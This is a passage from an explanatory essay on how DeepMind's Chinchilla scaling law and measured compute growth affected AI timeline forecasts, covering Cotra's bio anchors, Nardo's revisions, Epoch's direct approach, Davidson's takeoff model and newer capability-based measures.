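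| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

The first change Cotra listed was a lower bar for what counts as transformative. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would quickly build the rest. If AI researchers were ten years away from an AI scientist and suddenly got tools that made them ten times faster, they would be one year away.

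She had expected long horizons mainly because she thought AI would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, but a system for AI research might also manage without that ability. She therefore put significant weight on a new anchor in which training takes about as much compute as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. This anchor has a horizon of about one subjective second, compared with an average of 32 in her earlier short-horizon case. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She expected profits from AI to pay for faster research, gave some weight to deep learning's continued improvement with scale over the previous two years, and noted that scores on several tests had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

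Cotra also counted Chinchilla among her reasons for a later date. She wrote that her report had assumed data growing as N^0.8 and that DeepMind had shown it should grow as N. Since she started from a fixed model size, she took this to mean that a transformative model would need more data than she had thought. Slow commercial use of language models was another reason for a later date. She considered these reasons much weaker overall than those for an earlier date, so her median moved ten years earlier despite DeepMind's scaling rule.

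Her own figures show why the rule had so little effect. The correction to the price of computation was 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4, which almost exactly cancels Hilton's factor of ten. For anyone who fully accepted the one-second horizon, the compute requirement would fall by a further factor of 32.

Cotra's post included Chinchilla's scaling rule, but one commenter complained that it missed a major implication of the result, that the brain is undertrained. The commenter credited this argument to Shah. Chinchilla may also have influenced Cotra less directly, since it had exceeded forecasters' predictions on MMLU, one of the tests on which she noted surprisingly fast progress. But she named no model when she mentioned those tests and wasn't sure how much weight to give them, so there is little basis for crediting Chinchilla with any particular part of her revision.

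Cotra's probabilities were imprecise. Readers noticed that they implied a 3.75 per cent chance per year between 2036 and 2040, then only 1 per cent per year in the 2040s. Cotra answered that spending on training was rising from a low base and could not keep rising at that pace, so the chance of success in a given year should fall once spending slowed. But she also called the numbers volatile, and said she would have given meaningfully different estimates in 2020 on different days. A shift of two or three years from a change in one exponent is hard to distinguish from that variation.

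### The assumption that mattered more

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written for Astral Codex Ten in 2026, compares the forecast with what has happened since. It relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch's data to check the inputs to a later version of the model. Cotra had predicted the growth of spending and the fall in the price of computation fairly well. Her large error was in algorithmic progress. She expected the compute needed for a given result to fall by a factor of 1.3 a year, but the measured factor was 3.0. She also made smaller errors in the same direction, so she forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold.

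Cotra had based her estimate mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet halved about every 16 months, a factor of 1.7 a year. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow test than on something so broad. Astral Codex Ten argues that the opposite was true, because AlexNet's task was already easy by then and there was much more to gain at the frontier. Cotra had acknowledged that the estimate was weak, and said she had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model.

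The correction to the data rule applies once, but an error in a growth rate compounds every year. Based on the two figures for algorithmic progress alone, the error exceeded a factor of 10 in under three years and reached a factor of about 65 after five. For effective compute as a whole, it was more than a factor of 200 after five years.

Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to the model's target at about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. The table gives a simplified forecast of how long it would take to cover that distance at a constant rate, with and without the extra factor of ten from Chinchilla.

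| Growth in effective compute | Twelve orders of magnitude | With Chinchilla's extra factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times a year (Cotra) | 21.6 years | 23.4 years |
| 10.7 times a year (measured) | 11.7 years | 12.6 years |

Changing the growth rate moves the date by about ten years, and changing the data rule moves it by one or two. Cotra's actual median was later than the date in the first row, partly because she expected growth to slow. Tom Davidson's later version of the model also allows for AI speeding up its own development. When Crox put Epoch's figures into that version, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

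Nobody yet knows whether 2030 is right. Alexander's evidence against the 2050s is that most informed forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but forecasters influence one another, which weakens this evidence. The growth rates are better supported because researchers measured them, although work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that much of the measured algorithmic progress depends on training ever larger models.

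The anchors themselves, which had attracted most of the early criticism, mattered less. According to Astral Codex Ten, dropping all of them except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Alexander also thinks events have ruled out a horizon of seconds, since AI systems can already do tasks that take people much longer. This confuses the length of a task with Cotra's horizon, which is the length of a training example. She had always allowed that a model trained on short examples could do long tasks by breaking them into pieces.

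Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had noticed the underlying weakness earlier. Cotra's model used a single value for algorithmic progress and another for the falling price of computation, so its stated uncertainty was too narrow. For the data rule, by contrast, she had used a range of exponents wide enough to include the one DeepMind found. If she had also used a range for algorithmic progress, the forecast would have given more probability to early dates from the start.

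## Forecasts built on the new scaling law

Cotra's forecast needed a scaling law for only one of its steps. Two later attempts at forecasting started from DeepMind's law. In September 2022, Nardo examined how the law should change existing AI forecasts. In February 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI used the fitted formula to calculate the compute needed to train a model whose writing people cannot tell from a human expert's. Neither produced a date that deserves much trust. Whether Nardo's revisions shorten or lengthen a forecast often depends on assumptions the law can't settle, and the Epoch calculation requires knowing the loss far more precisely than anyone has measured it.

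### How developers had split their compute

The growth rates of Nardo's 45 models showed that developers had followed neither the 2020 rule nor DeepMind's before 2022. On the same trend lines, a typical model used about 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs by April 2022. The table shows how each rule would have divided that compute.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend of the 45 models | 51 billion | 250 billion | 5 |
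| 2020 rule | 117 billion | 106 billion | 0.9 |
| DeepMind's formula | 19 billion | 640 billion | 33 |

The typical model was 2.3 times smaller than the 2020 rule recommended and 2.6 times larger than DeepMind's formula recommended, almost midway between the two on a log scale. Nardo's own line for DeepMind's formula is slightly lower than the one used here, because it assumes about 30 per cent less compute than the parameter and token trends together imply. The trend averages over models of very different sizes, so it is weak evidence of what the largest developers intended.

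Nardo pointed out that developers who follow a mistaken scaling law may not discover the mistake. The 2020 rule gave them little reason to train on more than 300 billion tokens, so they didn't find out that more text would have helped. An earlier forecast by Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón had extended the past growth in parameters. Nardo instead expected developers to switch to DeepMind's rule, so new models would be smaller at first and then grow more slowly than before. The first part of this prediction came true within months, when Meta released LLaMA, whose largest model had about an eighth of PaLM's parameters.

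### Eight revisions

The table lists Nardo's eight revisions, starting with the one that inspired the most confidence.

| Revision | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Text runs out sooner | Compute-optimal training needs more of it. |
| AI masters some subjects earlier than others | Subjects with plenty of text have an advantage. |
| Owners of private text gain power | Public text will no longer be enough. |
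| Language models do more than memorise | They need fewer parameters for each token than the 2020 rule implied. |
| Advanced AI comes sooner through easy gains | Developers can improve their models immediately by correcting the split. |
| Advanced AI may come later | DeepMind's formula predicts a higher loss than the 2020 formula for most large models. |
| Biological anchors move | The direction depends on whether the anchor is parameters or data. |
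| Advanced AI comes sooner through better algorithms | Models use data inefficiently, so there is room to improve. |

The first three revisions concern the supply of text. All four that directly change the predicted date of advanced AI, which most readers wanted to know, are in the lower half of the list, where Nardo was less sure.

Nardo's conclusion that the model did more than memorise its training text is plausible, but the reason given for it is poor. Nardo reasoned that a model which only stored its training text would need twice as many parameters for twice as much text. That is roughly the growth pattern DeepMind found, so it is not evidence against memorisation. The absolute numbers are better evidence. Even at 32 bits per parameter, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters hold about 2.2 trillion bits, while encoding its training text at the loss the formula predicts for Chinchilla would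 take about 3.9 trillion. The model was too small to store all of its text, even in compressed form, though it could still have memorised parts of it.

DeepMind's formula predicts higher losses than the 2020 formula, but this gives little reason to expect a delay. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the 2020 formula predicts a loss of 1.38 and DeepMind's predicts 1.80. Nardo warned against comparing the two directly, because the 2020 formula has no minimum loss and must fail at some scale. The two research groups also used different text and divided it into tokens differently, so their losses are not measured on the same scale.

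Easy gains brought more capable models forward by months, but only once. A forecaster who extrapolates algorithmic progress has already allowed for discoveries of about this size, so they should move their predicted date forward by less than that.

### Untied shoelaces

Nardo compares language models with the human brain to make an argument about better algorithms. Under the 2020 rule, the main way to improve a model was to add parameters. The brain has far more parameters than any language model of the time, so it offered no evidence that a model could perform well with fewer parameters. Under DeepMind's rule, models are also short of data. The brain learns from much less text than a language model, which shows that better use of data is possible.

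Felix Hofstätter, a reader, thought this could just as easily lengthen a forecast, because new ideas arrive less predictably than new chips. Nardo replied with the analogy of a runner who reaches the halfway point of a marathon in an hour and a half, and whose friend expects her to finish in four hours. If the friend then hears that her shoelaces have been untied all along, he should expect an earlier finish, because the first half was more impressive than it seemed and she can still tie the laces. Someone who had not seen the halfway time should expect a later finish. Forecasters had already seen how well language models performed, so learning of a flaw in them should bring the expected date forward.

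Paradiddle objected that everyone knows how to tie a shoelace, but nobody knows how to make a model learn from as little text as a person does. Another reader, Matt Goldenberg, objected that discovering one large improvement suggests that more exist but also leaves one fewer to discover. Which effect matters more depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

Paradiddle's objection is the stronger one. The analogy fits the split between parameters and tokens well, because developers could correct that split as soon as they knew about the problem, but it fits data efficiency badly. The gap between models and people was already visible before DeepMind's paper, which mainly raised the value of closing it. By the estimate below, Llama 3's training text was about 4,000 times what a person takes in over 50 years. The fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues estimated from small experiments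 would close roughly a fifth of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

### Anchoring to data instead of parameters

Nardo suggested that forecasters could estimate when developers will train a model on as much data as a person receives, or as much as a person's whole line of ancestors received, instead of when they will train a brain-sized model. DeepMind's rule makes parameters grow more slowly and data grow faster, so a forecast based on parameters gives a later date and one based on data gives an earlier date.

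Nardo put a person's lifetime data at 5.48 million tokens, which is wrong. The stated factors are 100,000 words a day, two tokens per word, 365 days a year and 50 years:

100,000 × 2 × 365 × 50 = 3.65 billion tokens

The printed digits match the product for a 75-year life, 5.48 billion, so Nardo probably changed the number of years and also lost a factor of a thousand. A reader spotted the missing factor and suggested about 5 billion. Even 3.65 billion is a high estimate, since Nardo meant it as an upper bound and English text usually has fewer than two tokens per word. The figure of 146 trillion for ancestors, which uses two million years instead of 50, is correct.

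The next table applies Nardo's trend lines to each anchor, using 10 trillion parameters for the brain as in the earlier discussions of Cotra's forecast.

| Anchor | Date on the old trend | Date under DeepMind's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized model, 10 trillion parameters | January 2027 | June 2029 |
| One person's lifetime, 3.65 billion tokens | February 2017 | already passed |
| Two million years of ancestors, 146 trillion tokens | January 2030 | September 2027 |

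The same law moves the first anchor about 2.4 years later and the last about 2.4 years earlier, but it gives a forecaster no basis for choosing an anchor. The lifetime anchor is useless as a forecast, because developers passed it long ago without producing anything close to human ability. The ancestral anchor requires 46 times as much text as Nardo thought was publicly available, so it conflicts with the revision in which Nardo had the most confidence. It also counts everything those ancestors heard as training data, although children don't inherit what their parents learned from conversation.

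Jacob Cannell thought the main lesson of Nardo's report should have been to trust scaling laws less. Nardo knew that two contradictory laws had appeared within two years and expected more, so Nardo intended the report as a method for revising forecasts under any new law. Barnett and Besiroglu instead extended one law over many orders of magnitude.

### From loss to indistinguishable text

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, describe what Epoch calls the direct approach. They wanted to avoid the guesses about brains in Cotra's method, whose estimates of the required compute spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Their central assumption is that if nobody can distinguish a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert.

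A model that can imitate an expert can also match the expert's performance, but a model can match an expert without being able to imitate one. A chess program, for example, can beat every human while making moves that no human would make. The compute needed to imitate an expert is therefore an upper limit on the compute needed to match one, and a developer might find a method that needs less.

Barnett and Besiroglu begin by treating the fixed part of the Chinchilla loss formula, E, as the unpredictability of human writing. The rest, A/N^α + B/D^β, then measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of human writers, a distance called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

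The divergence measures how much each token helps an ideal judge decide whether a person or a model wrote a text. Such a judge would know the exact probability that each would have produced every token. If a person was twice as likely as the model to produce a token, the odds that a person wrote the text double. The divergence is the average amount by which each token changes the natural logarithm of these odds.

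Suppose the judge starts with even odds and stops at 90 per cent confidence, which means odds of nine to one. The logarithm of nine is 2.20. Since the judge stops at the wrong answer one time in ten, the average evidence at the end is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76. The expected number of tokens is therefore:

K = 1.76 / (A/N^α + B/D^β)

With DeepMind's constants, Chinchilla's loss is 0.246 above the minimum, so an ideal judge would need only about seven tokens. In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu states that, in general, halving this excess doubles the time a judge needs.

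Strictly, the loss gives the rate at which evidence builds up when a human wrote the text, but it doesn't determine the different rate that applies when the model wrote it. Barnett and Besiroglu also assume that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text, which they admit is a simplification.

Real judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply K by a "slowdown" factor. They had no measurements of it, but Epoch's staff estimated it at between about 10 and 290, with a median near 53. At the median, a judge would need about 380 tokens to identify Chinchilla. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the factor by comparing an ideal judge with volunteers who reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90 per cent sure of its source. The volunteers would be rewarded for speed and accuracy.

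### From text to compute

The next choice is how long a model must fool the judge before it counts as transformative. Barnett and Besiroglu chose scientific writing as the task because, they argued, a system able to automate science would transform the economy. In the interactive version of the model, Epoch AI puts an average paper at 5,600 tokens. Its 80 per cent interval for the required length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000, or nearly four papers.

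To last that long against a typical judge, a model's loss must be within 1.76 × 53 / 21,000, or about 0.0044, of the minimum. The formula then gives the way to reach that loss with the least compute, by the same steps as in the PaLM calculation.

| | DeepMind's constants | Epoch's refit |
|---|---|---|
| Length at which a typical judge identifies Chinchilla | 380 tokens | 600 tokens |
| Parameters needed for 21,000 tokens | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
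| Training tokens needed | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Compute needed (FLOP) | 1 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³² |

These are single calculations with the median inputs, whereas Epoch's model samples thousands of combinations of inputs. The result depends heavily on the fitted constants. The refit lowers the compute requirement about 400-fold because it implies that loss approaches the minimum faster.

Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) reports a similar change. Researchers at the group, which studies scenarios for advanced AI, put the refitted constants, which also make PaLM look less wasteful, into Epoch's published code. This lowered the median compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOPs, moved the median date for transformative AI from 2054 to 2044, and raised the chance of it arriving by 2030 from 10 to 19 per cent.

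Epoch AI allowed for some error in the constants, but it gave B a standard deviation of only 25 around 411, while the refitted value is 2,085. The simulation also draws B and β separately, although a higher β fits DeepMind's runs only if B is higher too. Raising β by one standard deviation without changing B would cut the data term at 100 billion tokens from 0.34 to 0.10. The page also prints A as 306 instead of 406. If the simulation used that number, the requirement came out a little more than half too low, which is a minor error by comparison.

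Guesses about the judge matter even more. The relation between compute and the length of convincing text is a straight line only on logarithmic axes, although Barnett and Besiroglu describe it as linear. Ten times the compute makes the convincing text only 1.4 or 1.5 times as long. A text ten times as long needs about 400,000 times the compute with Epoch's constants and 3 million times with DeepMind's.

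Convergence Analysis tested this in the interactive model, whose median date was then 2033. A tenfold increase in the required length moved the median to 2057. Assuming judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge moved it to 2076. No experiment had ruled out either assumption.

### From compute to a date

Epoch AI estimates when transformative AI will arrive by multiplying three projections: how much a developer will spend on one training run, how much computation a dollar will buy, and how far algorithmic progress will reduce the compute needed. In the simulation, transformative AI arrives when the product exceeds the compute requirement. The projections start from a training run costing $61 million in 2023. For language models, Epoch starts with the rate at which computer vision algorithms had improved, about 2.5-fold a year, and the simulation then adjusts that rate.

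Epoch AI first lowers the probability that the requirement is near 10²⁵ FLOPs, since developers had already trained a model with about that much compute and it had not transformed the economy. Because the method gives an upper limit, Epoch AI then reduces every estimate's distance from 10²⁵, measured in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths of what it was. A requirement of 10³⁵ becomes about 10³², a 700-fold reduction. This second adjustment is a matter of judgement, and it changes the median requirement more than correcting DeepMind's constants does.

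The version now on the page gives a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50 per cent by 2029, 57 per cent by 2030, 85 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2084. Epoch says these figures are the output of an extrapolation, not its researchers' overall view. An earlier set of default inputs gave a median of 2036. Replacing some of those inputs with predictions by superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, moved the median to 2065 and gave a 53 per cent chance by 2070. When asked directly, superforecasters put the chance by 2070 at 3.75 per cent.

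The date also assumes that developers can find enough text. Even with Epoch's refit, the median calculation needs 23 quadrillion tokens, almost 80 times the effective stock of 300 trillion that Epoch estimated in 2024. Better algorithms might reduce the number of tokens needed, but the forecasting model has no separate limit on data. With 300 trillion tokens, the scaling law's data term alone is 0.0106. A language model of unlimited size would then fool a typical judge for about 8,800 tokens, or one and a half papers, which is less than half the required length.

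### What loss does not measure

The forecaster Nuño Sempere called the direct approach elegant in an April 2023 review and wondered why earlier reports for Open Philanthropy had not tried it. The approach uses a definite threshold instead of a comparison with the brain, and researchers could test it on simpler tasks. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested predicting the compute needed to master noughts and crosses, chess and Go, then comparing those predictions with the compute developers actually used. They acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the method.

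The main objection is that predicting text well differs from being able to do a task. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with whether an argument is right, so a single wrong step can ruin a proof while barely changing the loss.

The direct approach has a partial answer. If a model made an obvious error in every paper and human experts never did, a judge could identify the model from a single paper. So if an ideal judge cannot identify a model over a long text, the model has no common flaw of this kind. This is a better argument than the claim that lower loss generally means more ability, and it would be persuasive if the forecast used an ideal judge.

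The forecast uses a human judge rather than an ideal one. At the median threshold, an ideal judge would still recognise the model after about 400 tokens. The human judge needs 53 times as much text, a multiple called the slowdown factor, because people overlook evidence, and some of what they overlook could be mistakes in the science. A less observant judge would also bring the forecast date forward without making the model any more competent. The slowdown factor therefore undermines the assumption that a model is competent if the judge can't distinguish its work from a human's.

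A second difficulty is uncertainty about the minimum loss, E. The threshold requires a loss within 0.0044 of E, but *Chinchilla Scaling* gives E a standard error of 0.03, about seven times larger. E is also the limit for one kind of model trained on one collection of text, and human writing may be more predictable than E implies. If its true unpredictability were 0.01 below E, no amount of compute would let such a model fool a typical judge for more than about 9,300 tokens. DeepMind's experiments can't exclude this, because DeepMind designed them to compare models whose losses were far above the minimum.

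DeepMind also measured loss on general text, most of it from the web. Adding more web pages could lower that loss without making a model better at science. Readers of the proposal also objected that scientists have to run experiments, and that text alone cannot show whether a new result is true. A convincing imitation of a paper might contain plausible but invented data. Barnett replied that he mainly wanted to predict when models could reason reliably over long texts, and agreed that this might not have an immediate economic effect. His forecast is easier to defend on those terms, but it no longer gives a date for transformative AI.

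Forecasters also can't tell from a model's loss which tasks it will be able to do, and when AI could replace researchers depends on those tasks. Chinchilla's gains over Gopher, for example, varied from task to task.

### Whether Davidson's takeoff model used the law

Tom Davidson's model is sometimes grouped with these forecasts because it also depends on training compute. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives a median estimate of about three years to get from AI that could automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

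Davidson's model uses the same distribution of compute requirements as Cotra's forecast, rather than deriving one from the Chinchilla law. It counts any better training method as an increase in "effective compute", meaning physical compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, so DeepMind's result can enter only as one of many such improvements. The model also doesn't treat data or training environments as separate inputs, so it has no equivalent of the Chinchilla law's B/D^β term.

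Davidson's model gives a median date of 2043 for full automation, ten years before Cotra's, although both use the same requirements. Its date is earlier because it allows for higher spending, AI that speeds up research, and the use of large amounts of compute to run models after training. The direct approach could supply a different requirement. One reader entered 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOPs into Davidson's model and got dates of 2029 and 2044.

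### What forecasters use in 2026

Forecasters now rely more on what AI systems can do than on predicted loss. A common measure is the task time horizon, which the testing organisation METR popularised. It is the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This addresses the main objection to the direct approach, because the tasks have definite outcomes and testers don't have to infer ability from how well a system imitates. However, testers need ever longer tasks as systems improve, and success on well-defined test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work.

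Forecasters also look at coding uplift, or how much faster programmers and researchers work with AI. This is directly relevant to forecasts like Davidson's, in which AI speeds up its own development, but writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more research. Revenue is harder to dismiss because customers are paying for the systems, but it also depends on prices, competition and how quickly companies adopt new tools. No formula explains the growth of any of these measures, so forecasters who use them are still extrapolating.

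Changes in training have also made the Chinchilla law less informative. It describes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow this with extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program rewards successful answers. They also let the model write out long chains of reasoning before it responds. The law's formula for loss doesn't include the compute used for either.

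OpenAI's 2024 charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show how much reasoning compute and reinforcement learning can matter. With 100 times as much compute for reasoning, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20 to 80 per cent, with no change to its pre-training. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, the score rose from about 33 to 66 per cent. A forecaster who knew only the model's parameters and training tokens would have missed both gains. The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning is also no longer small. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

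Reinforcement learning also weakens the logic of the direct approach, because it rewards a model for solving a problem whether or not a person would have solved it that way. A model can therefore become more capable while its writing becomes easier to recognise as a machine's. The length of text over which it passes for human could stay the same or fall as its task horizon grows.

The law is still useful for planning pre-training and estimating how much text a larger model will need. Long reasoning strengthens the case for overtraining a smaller model, because the model writes more tokens for each answer.
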